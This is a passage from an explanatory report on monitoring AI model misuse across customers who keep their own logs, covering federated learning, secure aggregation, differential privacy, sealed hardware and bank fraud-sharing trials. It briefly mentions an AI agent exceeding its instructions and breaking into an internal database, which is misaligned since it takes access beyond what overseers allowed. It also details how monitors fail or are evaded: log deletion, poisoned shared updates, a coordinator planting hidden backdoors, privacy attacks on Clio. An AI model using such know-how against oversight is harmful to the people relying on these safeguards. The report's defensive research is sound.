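Anthropic's and OpenAI's published descriptions don't make clear whether their software compares data from different customers. Anthropic writes that effective detection means correlating data "across time and accounts," and OpenAI mentions people who coordinate across accounts. But one customer may hold many accounts, so both statements would be true even if the software analyzed each customer's data separately.

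The software appears to search each customer's logs separately, since each customer has its own storage and keys and receives its own alerts. To compare the text of two banks' requests, the software would have to open both banks' logs in one search or take something out of each, such as a summary or an embedding. Anthropic and OpenAI describe neither method. Customers who wanted to keep control of their logs might well object to both, even if no person read the results.

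A developer could compare alerts across customers without reading the text. OpenAI receives a category and a severity for each alert, so it could notice, for example, that five customers had the same kind of alert on one afternoon. The classifier results that Anthropic keeps under its ordinary zero-retention agreements would allow a similar comparison. Neither company describes doing this, but the design would not prevent it.

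Such a comparison could reveal more if the categories were more specific. Suppose 2,000 customers each get a false alert for suspected password theft once every 200 days, which makes ten alerts on an average day. An operation that set off five more would raise the count to 15, but chance alone produces 15 or more on about one day in twelve. If a narrower category produced only one false alert a month across all the customers, five in an afternoon would be very hard to explain as chance.

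Comparing alerts also fails when the evidence at each customer is too weak to trigger one. The password messages triggered no alerts at any customer, so there would be nothing to compare, and the weak evidence that a pooled monitor needs would stay in the customers' storage.

Learning from cases is also harder because Anthropic does not use the data in its new system to train models or classifiers, according to Pogorelec. If one bank discovers a new way of disguising an attack, Anthropic cannot use the example from that bank's logs to protect other banks. Its researchers could still build a better classifier from their own tests or from cases on other services, and a customer could choose to tell them what it found.

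Suspected child sexual abuse material is the main exception to these privacy rules. US law requires OpenAI to report it, so the company keeps flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention. AWS may also store and review such images, and may report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation. Both companies can therefore offer zero data retention and still report this material. Neither company's rules include a comparable arrangement for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

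### When a customer ignores its alerts

Under Anthropic's system, the customer investigates its own staff. This suits large banks, which helped design the system and already have teams that watch for dishonest employees. A small company may have nobody to read the alerts. Gogia said of OpenAI's version that zero data retention moves the work of investigating to the customer rather than removing it, and the same applies here.

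OpenAI has the clearest remedy when a customer neglects alerts. It knows each alert's category and severity, so it can act on its own, although it has to judge the case without reading the flagged text. It could also impose the arrangement that lets its staff read that text. The written notice is fair to an honest customer, but if the people misusing the model receive it, they can stop or move elsewhere before the storage begins.

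When AWS's abuse detection finds a possible violation, AWS emails the customer and may suspend the customer if it doesn't reply. A dishonest customer could reply with a plausible but false explanation. Under the ordinary rule, AWS could check that explanation against the stored text, but its staff cannot read the text of customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply to customers temporarily exempt from data storage, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. But an alert about a pattern may reach only the customer. If it does, and the customer ignores it, Anthropic would have to rely on its classifiers to recognize a single request as dangerous, and the new system exists because those classifiers miss some attacks.

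### Stolen credentials

The customer's and developer's interests are closest when a thief uses the customer's access. Anthropic cites such theft as one reason for monitoring traffic over time, since a stolen key looks valid and only unusual behavior reveals the thief. The customer also wants the theft detected, because it pays for the thief's use and other things may have been stolen along with the key.

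The customer can often judge such a case better than the developer can. In the ShinyHunters investigation, intruders used one stolen key for about three weeks. Thirty days of logs would cover the whole episode, and the key's owner would know at once whether its staff had any reason to attack a French retail chain, while Anthropic would have had to ask. The same applies when an AI agent exceeds its instructions and breaks into an internal database, which Anthropic's system is also meant to catch. A company has little reason to ignore an alert of this kind.

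A thief who uses keys from several customers is harder to catch. If the customers whose keys the French-speaking activist stole had kept separate logs, each would have seen only part of the campaign. One customer might have recognized its part and cancelled its key, but the activist could have kept using the other keys, and those customers would have had no warning unless someone told them.

If the evidence stays in the customer's cloud account, an intruder with enough control of that account, like the one in Google's case, might delete the logs or alerts. Good access controls make this harder. A copy of each alert outside the account would also help, as would OpenAI's category and severity data.

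Bedrock's settings give some protection against an intruder turning off storage. The intruder would lose access to the models that require it, unless the customer had an exemption. An organisation can also set a central rule that limits which settings its accounts may choose. AWS's examples use such rules to forbid storage, but a security team could presumably write one that forbids turning it off.

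### Without a live connection

These systems work only if the model, the stored logs and the scanning software are connected. The developer or cloud company runs and updates the scanning software and can stop serving the model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 only through online services, so its published rules do not show how it would apply the same safeguards on an air-gapped system.

Much of the design would still work in an air-gapped deployment, where the customer already stores its own logs, holds its own keys and has its own staff review suspicious activity. The customer lacks only the scanning software. A developer could deliver it on the same drive as the model, but could not stop anyone from switching it off. The software could find the 300 variations at the bank, because they are all in one set of logs, but it could not link the five password messages, because each is in a different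 site's logs.

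## Finding shared patterns without sharing logs

Scanning software at an isolated site can search only that site's logs, so the sites would have to cooperate to link the five password messages. Researchers have developed several ways for organisations to compute a joint result while each keeps its own records. They designed most of these methods for other purposes, such as improving phone keyboards, and only a few studies have applied them to language model misuse. We assume for now that the sites can exchange small messages over an approved channel.

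### Training a classifier together

In federated learning, several sites train one model by exchanging updates to it while keeping their data. To train a misuse classifier this way, each site needs some prompts that its staff have labelled harmful or harmless. One round has four steps:

1. A coordinator, perhaps the developer, sends every site the current classifier, which is a list of numbers.
2. Each site k trains the classifier on its own nₖ labelled prompts, which produces a changed list, wₖ.
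3. Each site sends back its changed list, but no prompts.
4. The coordinator averages the lists, giving more weight to sites with more examples.

With K sites, the new classifier is

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

and the next round starts from there. If staff at the five sites eventually label the password message as harmful, the classifier at a sixth site may learn to give such messages a higher score before anyone there has seen one. This restores some of the developer's lost ability to learn from cases. It doesn't link anything, because the result is still a per-account monitor and nobody finds out that five sites received the same message.

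Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, used 509 prompts to train and test a small classifier that detects attempts to override a model's instructions. Jayathilaka divided the training prompts among three simulated sites with very different shares of malicious prompts. After ten rounds of training, the classifier labelled all 102 test prompts correctly. A classifier trained on all the data in one place did the same, so the test was too easy to show whether federated training reduces accuracy. Jayathilaka acknowledges that real attacks would be more varied and harder to detect.

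Real sites would also have very few harmful examples to learn from. In the earlier example of a million requests spread over a hundred sites, each site had one harmful request, which its staff might not find. *SafeLM* (2026) describes a federated system that detected harmful text with 98.0% accuracy. The system balanced its data by adding artificial examples of the rarer category. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, more than removing any other component. But accuracy is a poor measure when misuse is rare, because a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate if one request in 10,000 is harmful.

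When sites see different attacks, averaging can also dilute what the smaller sites learn. Suppose a large hospital with 8,000 labelled prompts gets 0.2 for one of the classifier's numbers. Two clinics with 1,000 prompts each have seen a new attack and get 0.9 and 0.7. The average, weighted by number of prompts, is 0.32, which is much closer to the hospital's value than to either clinic's.

*Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) tries to avoid this by letting each participant choose its partners. The Fediverse is a network of independently run social media servers, many of which have few labelled posts. Each server trains its own model, looks for servers with similar needs and exchanges model parameters with them directly. This improved the detection of harmful posts by 12.69% over models that the servers trained alone, but the average score was only 0.71 on a scale where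 1 means no missed cases and no false flags. Choosing similar partners could also make it harder to detect misuse by a contractor who works at both a bank and a hospital, since those two sites might never exchange updates.

### Adding numbers that nobody can read

Federated learning keeps prompts at the site, but the updates can still reveal them. For example, suppose a site trains the simple classifier from the first section, p = σ(w · x + b), for one step on a single prompt, with y = 1 if the prompt is harmful and y = 0 if it isn't. The change in w is proportional to (p − y)x, and the change in b to (p − y). Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x, the numbers that represent the prompt.

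Training on many prompts at once obscures individual prompts but does not make them safe from recovery. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that recovers training text even when sites train only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* presents experimental evidence that averaging does not protect each participant's data.

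Secure aggregation addresses part of this problem by revealing the sum of many sites' numbers without revealing any single site's number. Suppose sites A, B and C want to know how many suspicious password requests they received in total. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one site adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own.

| Site | True count | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | Number sent |
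|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50 | +31 | | 85 |
| B | 7 | −50 | | +12 | −31 |
| C | 2 | | −31 | −12 | −41 |
| Total | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The coordinator sees only the last column. The masks cancel when the numbers are added, so the coordinator learns that there were 13 requests in total but not how many each site had. Real systems draw the masks from a very large range and use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so the coordinator can't infer anything about a site's count from its masked number alone.

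The same method works for classifier updates, which are also lists of numbers, and for counts of each pattern the sites have agreed to look for. It is much less useful for general suspicion scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, adding up all the scores detected the operation only 6% of the time. The total also doesn't show which sites contributed to it, so a coordinator that finds a worrying pattern has to ask every site to check its logs.

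If site C goes offline before sending its number, its masks with A and B don't cancel and the total is meaningless. Older protocols fix this with extra rounds of messages, so participants have to stay online. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google protocol in which each device submits its data in a single message. Small committees of devices then help unlock the total. Google plans to use the protocol to measure how well safety classifiers work on Android phones without seeing the content that triggered them. A developer whose classifiers run at isolated sites has much the same problem.

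A total can still expose one site's number if the other sites are all fakes that the coordinator secretly controls, because it can subtract their numbers. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) calls such fake participants a major challenge for secure aggregation. Fakes should be harder to add to a group of customers who know each other than to a pool of millions of phones, but the customers would need a way to check the list of participants.

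Secure aggregation also makes sabotage harder to notice. A customer could try to teach the shared classifier that the customer's own attack is harmless. In a plain average of 200 sites, one site can shift the result by any amount if it sends a change 200 times as large as the shift it wants. Limiting the size of each update prevents this, but a group of dishonest sites could still do damage. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) tests a filter for harmful updates when between a fifth and half of the participants are malicious. In one set of tests, a safety score from a judging model fell from about 50 to 35 as the malicious share rose across that range, although the filter held up well in others.

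A filter of this kind has to examine each site's update, and secure aggregation prevents that. SafeLM combines encrypted updates with an averaging method meant to tolerate bad ones, so designers can get some privacy and some protection from bad updates. But no averaging method helps if a customer's leaders are misusing the model and report a count of zero.

The coordinator may be dishonest too. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that a coordinator could plant hidden misbehaviour in a jointly trained model despite secure aggregation and light noise. More noise would have made training unstable. If a customer worries about what its supplier might put into future versions of a model, as the Pentagon does, it would probably want someone other than the supplier to run the averaging.

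### Differential privacy and rare operations

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one contributor. Suppose x and x′ are two collections of data that are identical except that one site's report is missing from one of them. A randomized procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a site's report as without it. Someone who reads the result therefore learns little about whether that site reported anything.

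The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise to each count. Laplace noise of scale 1 is positive half the time and exceeds a positive number t with probability

½e^(−t)

If each site reports at most one pattern, adding or removing a site changes at most one count by one. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1 to each count then gives differential privacy with ε = 1.

Suppose 200 sites look for shared misuse, and an operation has reached five of them. The coordinator adds noise to the count for every candidate pattern and investigates those above a threshold T. With N candidates that no site has reported, noise alone pushes about N · ½e^(−T) of them over the threshold. To allow one false alarm on average, the coordinator must set T = ln(N/2).

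| Candidate patterns | Threshold | Chance of finding an operation at 5 sites | Chance of finding an operation at 15 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 83% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 8.5 | 1.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.1 | 0.01% | 92% |

The coordinator will almost certainly miss an operation at five sites when its list has a million candidates, but will find it about 83% of the time when the list has 100, using the same reports and noise. Shortening the list lowers the threshold by about nine sites, so knowing what to look for can make up for a lack of data. A developer could build a short list from cases on its hosted service, such as the Bangladeshi operation that always requested 15 headlines and three stories, but the list would not include new kinds of operations.

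The example makes detection look easier than it would be, because it assumes that no innocent site ever reports a pattern and that each site reports only one. If a site could report ten, it could change ten counts, so the noise would have to be ten times as large. The threshold for 100 candidates would then rise to about 39 sites.

Repeated reports require even more noise. Under the simplest accounting rule, the values of ε for separate reports add up. To publish weekly counts and keep the total at 1 for the year, the coordinator would need noise of scale 52. The threshold for 100 candidates would then be about 203, more than the number of sites. More careful accounting reduces the noise somewhat, but frequent monitoring would probably require a weaker privacy guarantee.

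When nobody can list the candidate patterns in advance, a system can count only the patterns that sites report, add noise to the counts and discard the small totals. Google used this kind of method to discover words that many people type, according to InfoQ (2025). It avoids false alarms from a million empty counts, but it still has to hide a pattern that only one site reported. With noise of scale 1, keeping the chance of revealing such a pattern to at most one in a million requires a threshold of about 14 sites, so this method, too, misses an operation at five sites.

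The sites could agree to leave out the noise for a few serious patterns and rely on secure aggregation alone. Participants would then see exact counts, but if a count were one, they might guess which bank or hospital had the problem.

### Comparing exact traces

Two sites that already have lists of suspicious items can compare them with private set intersection, which reveals only the entries the lists share. Suppose a bank and a hospital each have a list of internet domains from suspicious requests. In one common method, both first turn each domain x into a number H(x) using the same public formula. The bank then raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the hospital raises its numbers to a secret power b. They use a form of arithmetic that makes it impractical to work out the secret power from the result.

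The two sites then exchange the scrambled numbers, and each raises the other's numbers to its own power. A domain on both lists becomes H(x)^(ab) whichever list it came from, so the two versions match. The entries that don't match look random.

If the sites exchanged H(x) directly, the hospital could calculate it for any domain and check whether the bank had that domain. Raising the values to secret powers prevents this, although a dishonest participant can still fill its own list with guesses.

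Private set intersection works well for stolen keys, domains and file fingerprints. If all five password messages sent staff to the same fake login page, the sites could discover the shared domain. They would find no match if the attacker registered a different domain for each target, because changing even one character produces an unrelated number. Reworded prompts fail to match for the same reason. The basic method also compares only two lists at a time. Because 200 sites form 19,900 pairs, a large group would need a version that handles many lists at once.

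### Comparing reworded prompts

Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, developed a method for finding reworded attacks across Microsoft's own AI services, which keep separate logs and may not share users' prompts with one another. When one service detects a suspicious prompt, the software removes names and other personal details and computes an embedding of the rest. It replaces each positive number in the embedding with 1 and every other number with 0. It then flips each of these bits at random with probability

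1 / (e^α + 1)

where α is a privacy setting. Smaller values flip more bits and give more privacy. The service sends the resulting fingerprint to the other services. Each compares it with fingerprints of its own past prompts, counts the positions where the bits differ, and reports only how many close matches it found.

With α set to 2, the software flips about 92 of a fingerprint's 768 bits. Two random fingerprints differ in about 384 positions, so similar fingerprints can still match despite a lot of noise. Gill and colleagues had a language model paraphrase known attacks, then tested whether the method could distinguish pairs of an attack and its paraphrase from pairs of unrelated harmless prompts. It scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older way of finding near-duplicates.

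They also searched for attacks in a collection of 100,000 prompts, most of them harmless. The closest match was correct 79.2% of the time, and at least one of the closest five was correct 92.9% of the time. With unprotected embeddings, the closest match was correct 85.3% of the time. Stronger privacy reduced accuracy further. When α was 1, the closest match in a collection of 50,000 prompts was correct only 44% of the time. Every search had a correct answer somewhere in the collection, so the test doesn't show how often a site with no related attack would wrongly report a match.

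The formal privacy guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because α applies to each bit separately. One prompt affects all 768 bits, so in the worst case the value of ε for the whole prompt is 768 × 2, or 1,536, which guarantees almost no privacy. Someone who guesses a prompt's text can also compute its fingerprint and check whether it is unusually close to the one that a service sent. Gill and colleagues did not test whether anyone could reconstruct prompts from fingerprints. The method therefore seems better suited to sharing fingerprints of a few probably malicious prompts than of entire logs.

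Every copy of the password message at the five sites scored too low to be flagged, so somebody would have to become suspicious first. If an employee at one site fell for the message and reported it, the other four could search their old logs for similar requests. The search is fast enough for ordinary computers. Comparing 968 attacks with 100,000 stored prompts took 0.38 seconds.

### Joint analysis inside sealed hardware

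A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Outsiders can check which program it is running before they send it any data, using a signed fingerprint of the code that the hardware produces. This check is called attestation. In theory, several sites could send their logs to such an environment, which would run a monitor on the combined data without anyone being able to look inside.

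Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a system that Google uses to study how people use AI features on their devices. A group of isolated sites could adapt it as follows:

1. The sites agree on the analysis program and publish its code. An access policy lists the programs that may read the data and the privacy settings they must use.
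2. Each site checks that the policy and the software that manages the encryption keys appear in a public record. It then encrypts its logs, attaches the policy and uploads them.
3. The key-management software, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives decryption keys only to the programs that the policy allows.
4. Those programs analyze the logs and add noise to the results.
5. The coordinator receives the noisy results but never the logs.

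In one use of Google's system, a small language model sorts transcripts from a recording app by topic. The software resets the model after each upload so that nothing carries over to the next. This protects privacy, but unlike a pooled monitor, the model never compares one person's text with another's. Google plans to add clustering with differential privacy.

A different program could make the comparison, group the five password messages, add their scores of 0.4 each and start a review at the fourth message, as the pooled monitor did in the earlier example. It could also send the result only to the affected sites, if the others agreed in advance. Of these methods, only sealed hardware could find a reworded message across sites before anyone suspected it. However, the program would have to reveal a group of five, so it could not offer the strong differential privacy of the 200-site example.

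The participants would no longer have to trust the coordinator with their logs, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspects the published code. Google's design assumes that the manufacturer does not collude with the company running the analysis. Someone competent has to inspect the code because attestation shows which program is running, not whether it is safe.

Even correct code can leak information through side channels, such as how long a task takes, how large an encrypted file is or which parts of memory the program uses. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet protect against these leaks, and Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new ones. Gascón and Raykova's protocol runs secure aggregation inside the sealed hardware, so a break-in would not expose any individual's data. But it is designed to add up values, and a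 pooled monitor needs to read and compare text.

Operators of many isolated sites would object simply because the logs leave the building. A law or contract that forbids this may make no exception for encrypted copies.

### Summaries of how people use a model

Developers already use a less formal kind of privacy protection to study their own traffic. Anthropic's Clio, for example, shows analysts only descriptions of groups of conversations. It drops small groups and has a model check the remaining descriptions for private details.

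Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum group sizes and final privacy check for safety investigations, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. The investigation that uncovered the network of spam accounts was therefore not bound by the limits that protect users in Clio's published research. Even without those limits, Tamkin and colleagues do not consider Clio useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

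Minimum group sizes also protect privacy less than they seem to. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations, using 50 conversations as an example minimum group size. By planting conversations of their own, they extracted the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases and were almost always right when they claimed success. They argue that only formal guarantees can rule out such attacks.

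Anthropic disagrees about how realistic this attack is. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that an attacker would not know when a study was taking place or what it was about, and that the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. The company now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has let three outside research groups design studies with it. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed. However, they linked one group of users to a popular software project, and Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

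Anthropic's argument is reasonable for occasional studies of a huge public service. It would be weaker for a permanent system shared by 200 sites, because a dishonest participant would know when the system was running and what it was looking for, and that participant's conversations would make up a larger share of the data. Raising the minimum group size would improve privacy, but a minimum of 50 would already exclude a group of five password messages.

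*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this approach with differential privacy. The software adds noise when it chooses the centres of the groups and counts the conversations in each, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The software adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's summary from the most common keywords without seeing the conversations.

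The researchers compared the results with summaries from a simplified copy of Clio that had no formal privacy guarantee.

| Privacy setting | ε for choosing groups | ε for keywords | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% |

Between the very low and high settings, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. A language model judge preferred the remaining summaries to the non-private ones 62–70% of the time, but gave both kinds very low scores when it rated them separately. The clearest loss was the topics that disappeared. The researchers could not tell which ones, but noise hides small groups most easily, and a misuse operation would often be a small group.

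Even Urania's "high privacy" setting is weaker than the one in the 200-site example. Its total ε is at least 4 when the noise added to group sizes is counted, compared with 1 in the example. Urania also protects one conversation at a time, so a person with many conversations gets less protection. Isolated customers would presumably want to hide everything about their site, including thousands of conversations at once, which would take far more noise.

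### Every method needs messages

The table shows what each method would require from a site and how it would handle the password messages.

| Method | What the site sends | What comes back | Could it link the five password messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | A classifier update in every round | A better classifier | No, but it may help catch the next one |
| Secure aggregation | Masked counts | Totals for agreed patterns | Yes, if the pattern is on the list |
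| Private set intersection | Scrambled list entries | Entries on both lists | Only through an exact detail, such as a domain |
| Noisy fingerprints | A fingerprint, or a number of matches | Numbers of matches from other sites | Yes, after one site becomes suspicious |
| Sealed hardware | Encrypted logs | Whatever the agreed program releases | Yes, if the program may report small groups |

A site with a restricted connection could use any of these methods if its security rules allowed the messages. At an air-gapped site, someone has to carry each message by hand. If a courier could make one exchange a month, the ten rounds of training in Jayathilaka's test would take about ten months. Google's sealed system would need changes because its key-management software erases encryption keys after they expire, and logs that arrived later would be unreadable. A single masked count per site would be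 easier to deliver, but the total would be only as recent as the slowest site's report.

Privacy protections can also make it harder to get a message approved. Security staff who check files leaving a classified network need to see what is in them. A masked count or an encrypted log looks like random data, as would an encrypted stolen document. Staff could inspect the software that produced the file, or create the file themselves on a separate machine, but either would take more work than reading a short report in plain language.

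Some sites may accept incoming files but forbid all outgoing ones. They could still install a jointly trained classifier or search their logs for a pattern that others had found. If all five sites with the password message followed this rule, none could report its copy, and the count for that pattern would stay at zero.

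## What shared fraud detection among banks achieved

Banks have tried several of these methods on a similar problem. Stolen money usually passes through more than one institution, but each bank sees only the payments into and out of its own accounts.

Suppose a fraudster persuades a pensioner to send $9,000 from Bank A to an account at Bank B. The account's owner is a money mule, someone who passes on criminal money for a fee. Within an hour the mule keeps $300 and sends $2,900 to each of three accounts at Bank C, whose owners withdraw the cash that afternoon. Bank A sees a customer log in correctly and make one large payment. Bank B sees money arrive and leave quickly, which also happens when someone sells a car and pays off debts. Bank C sees three modest deposits and three withdrawals.

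If one innocent payment in a hundred looks this odd at each of the three banks, no bank has strong evidence of fraud on its own. But if the oddities were independent, only one innocent chain in a million would look this odd at all three. They are not quite independent, since a house purchase can look unusual at every bank it touches, but the whole chain is still much stronger evidence than any one part.

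Payment records also link accounts across banks. Bank A's record lists the receiving account at Bank B, and Bank B's records list the accounts at Bank C, so an investigator with all three sets of records can trace the money. The five password messages contain no such link between sites.

### Four trials with artificial payments

Four trials indicate roughly how much banks could gain by working together. The payment-messaging network Swift (2025) ran one with 13 financial institutions. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, ran two through its technology arm, the BIS Innovation Hub. *Project Aurora* (2023) examined money laundering across borders, and *Project Hertha*, run jointly with the Bank of England, examined payments within one country. The fourth was a contest for privacy technology organised by the US and UK governments. Asif, Min and colleagues, who won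 the US prize for detecting financial crime, describe their entry in *U.S.-U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*.

| Trial | Data | Baseline | Result with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 10 million artificial transactions | A model trained on one institution's data | Twice as effective at finding known frauds |
| Aurora | Artificial payments among 155,250 people and businesses | Fixed rules at each institution, which found up to 25% of launderers | About 60–75% of launderers found |
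| Hertha | 308 million artificial transactions from 1.8 million accounts | Machine learning at each bank, which found 44% of illicit accounts | 49% of illicit accounts found |
| Prize winner | About 3 million artificial transactions | The payment network's own data, with a score of 0.91 out of 1 | A score of 0.97 |

None of the four results came from real payments. Hertha's researchers generated their own data because they knew of no comparable real data with the illicit accounts marked. The results also have very different baselines, so the table can't show which method is best. Swift's announcement does not give the detection rates, so "twice as effective" could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

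### How much of Aurora's gain came from sharing

Aurora used artificial payment data covering two months and 29 institutions in six countries. The researchers planted laundering schemes in the data, including networks that split illicit money among layers of accounts and then gathered it again. Pooling protected records across borders raised the share of launderers found from 25% to about 75%.

This comparison overstates the value of sharing, because the software changed too. One institution that shared nothing found more than twice as many launderers after it replaced its fixed rules with machine learning. At least half the improvement therefore seems to have come from better software.

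| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives, compared with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning at each institution alone | Over 50% | 40% |
| Federated learning among all institutions | A little under 70% | 40% |
| Records pooled within each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Records pooled within each country, with federated learning between countries | 70% | Over 75% |
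| Records pooled across borders | About 75% | 80% |

Federated learning helped each institution find more launderers, but it reduced false positives no more than machine learning at a single institution did. It could also miss connections between launderers, because each institution still analysed only its own payments. This is probably the most useful result of the four trials for isolated AI sites, because a jointly trained misuse classifier would have the same limit.

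To protect the pooled records, the researchers first tried to encrypt everything in a form that could be analysed without decryption, but the encrypted data became too large to handle, even with 70 gigabytes of memory. They then encrypted only the identifying details and added random noise to the rest.

### A fairer comparison

Hertha's baseline was stronger because each bank already used machine learning. The researchers divided the accounts among eight artificial banks and planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. Each bank knew a great deal about its own customers. The payment system's operator could see payments between all the banks, but only their time, amount and purpose, and a pseudonym for each account.

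The operator alone found 39% of the illicit accounts, while the banks found 44%. Its view of the whole network did not make up for knowing less about each customer. A developer that compared many isolated sites could have the same disadvantage, because it would know less than each site about what employees' jobs require.

When the banks used the operator's risk scores alongside their own data, their detection rate for money laundering was 49%. The gain was larger for types of laundering that the models had not seen in training, where detection rose from 33% to 41%. Sharing doubled accuracy for some complicated schemes with many accounts at different banks. It helped much less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed bank transfers with cash.

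Every monitor in this comparison flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest, and about 1% of accounts were illicit. Because these numbers were about equal, if a monitor found 49% of the illicit accounts, about 49% of its flags were also correct. Even with sharing, about half the flagged accounts belonged to innocent customers. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall improvement "material, but small."

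The banks also had to learn when to trust the operator. They did worse relying on its scores alone than using their own monitors. Banks did best when they added the operator's score to their models and used the outcomes of past investigations to learn which kinds of laundering the operator was good at finding.

### What the prize tested

The prize organisers wanted to know how much privacy protection would reduce accuracy. Qi explains in *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* that every team had to submit a second version of its software that worked on centralised data without privacy protection. Seven teams submitted complete entries on financial crime, and four became finalists. Other researchers then had two and a half weeks, with full access to the finalists' code, to look for ways to extract private data.

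The organisers based the artificial banking data on data from BNY Mellon and Deutsche Bank, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Swift supplied artificial transactions. The teams had to find anomalous payments, which made up about 1% of the transactions in the data that Asif and colleagues used.

Their measure was average precision, which is 1 if a model ranks every anomalous payment above every normal one. A model that used only the payment network's data scored 0.91. Adding the banks' data raised this to 0.97, and the federated version did about as well as the centralised one. *HybridFL* (Khan, ten Thij and colleagues, 2026) applied a different federated design to Swift data from the same contest and also reports results comparable to a centralised model.

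The banks in the contest had little to add to the network's data, which already covered every payment. The only important thing missing was each account's status (normal, under monitoring or suspended). The improvement in the winning entry therefore came from sharing conclusions the banks had already reached, which is much easier than finding a pattern nobody has noticed.

The scores also depend heavily on the artificial data. On the same measure, Hertha's banks scored 0.44 alone and 0.50 with help from the payment system, and people in the industry told the researchers that anything above 0.3 was high for this kind of task. The prize winner scored 0.91 before any sharing, probably because the planted anomalies were easy to spot. Unlike the planted criminals, whose behavior was set by the designers, real ones also change their methods when banks start to catch them.

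Swift planned to use real transactions in a second phase. The web page for the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora*, last updated in July 2025, lists the project as ongoing and includes real-world tests among its aims.

### Sharing real suspicions

Some banks already exchange information about real customers, usually under laws written for the purpose. Section 314(b) of the USA Patriot Act of 2001 lets American financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. They must register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, and are protected from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow its rules. In the example, Bank B could ask Bank A whether the $9,000 came from a fraud victim, and then warn Bank C.

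Participation is voluntary, and thousands of institutions have registered, but the number registered does not measure how often they ask each other questions or how much crime the answers reveal. Someone also has to become suspicious before asking, and the mule's account at Bank B looked fairly ordinary.

Singapore's COSMIC platform, which the country's central bank launched in April 2024, is more centralised. It began with six large banks: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. A bank can use it to request information about a customer, send information to another bank or place an alert that the other participants can see. A bank can share information only if the customer's behaviour shows enough warning signs to pass a set threshold, which is higher for alerts than for requests.

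COSMIC began with a narrow scope, covering the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The fraud against the pensioner would probably fall outside it unless the money passed through a suspicious company. The limited scope reduces the intrusion into ordinary customers' affairs, but it also leaves criminals who operate outside it unaffected.

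Five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank) founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands in 2020 to search their combined transactions for patterns that no single bank could see. They replaced customers' names with pseudonyms and concentrated on business accounts. A proposed law would have let banks jointly monitor payments above €100, including those of private individuals. The Dutch data protection authority objected that this would amount to mass surveillance.

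New EU rules then made the original plan hard to sustain. Article 75 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, adopted in 2024 and applicable from July 2027, allows banks to form partnerships for sharing information if they notify their supervisors and assess the effects on privacy. They may share transaction data mainly about customers who present a higher risk or whose risk they need more information to judge. Searching everybody's payments for unknown networks does not fit these limits, and the Dutch banks cut back their scheme in 2024.

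The American, Singaporean and European rules all make it easier to share information about someone a bank already has reason to examine, and give much less support to searching everyone's records. Sharing that begins with a suspect is less intrusive and may work well, as Khilar's searches from a few known accounts did, but it does not help detect an operation in which every part looks ordinary.

### When a mistaken suspicion spreads

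If a bank wrongly suspects a customer of fraud and closes the account, the customer can usually go to another bank. But if the first bank shares its suspicion, other banks may refuse the customer too. Someone without a bank account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, so a false positive can do far more damage when banks share their suspicions.

According to the BIS Innovation Hub, the risk of penalties already leads banks to report too many customers to the authorities and to drop customers who might cause trouble, a practice known as de-risking. A bank loses little by closing an innocent customer's account but can face a large fine for keeping a criminal's.

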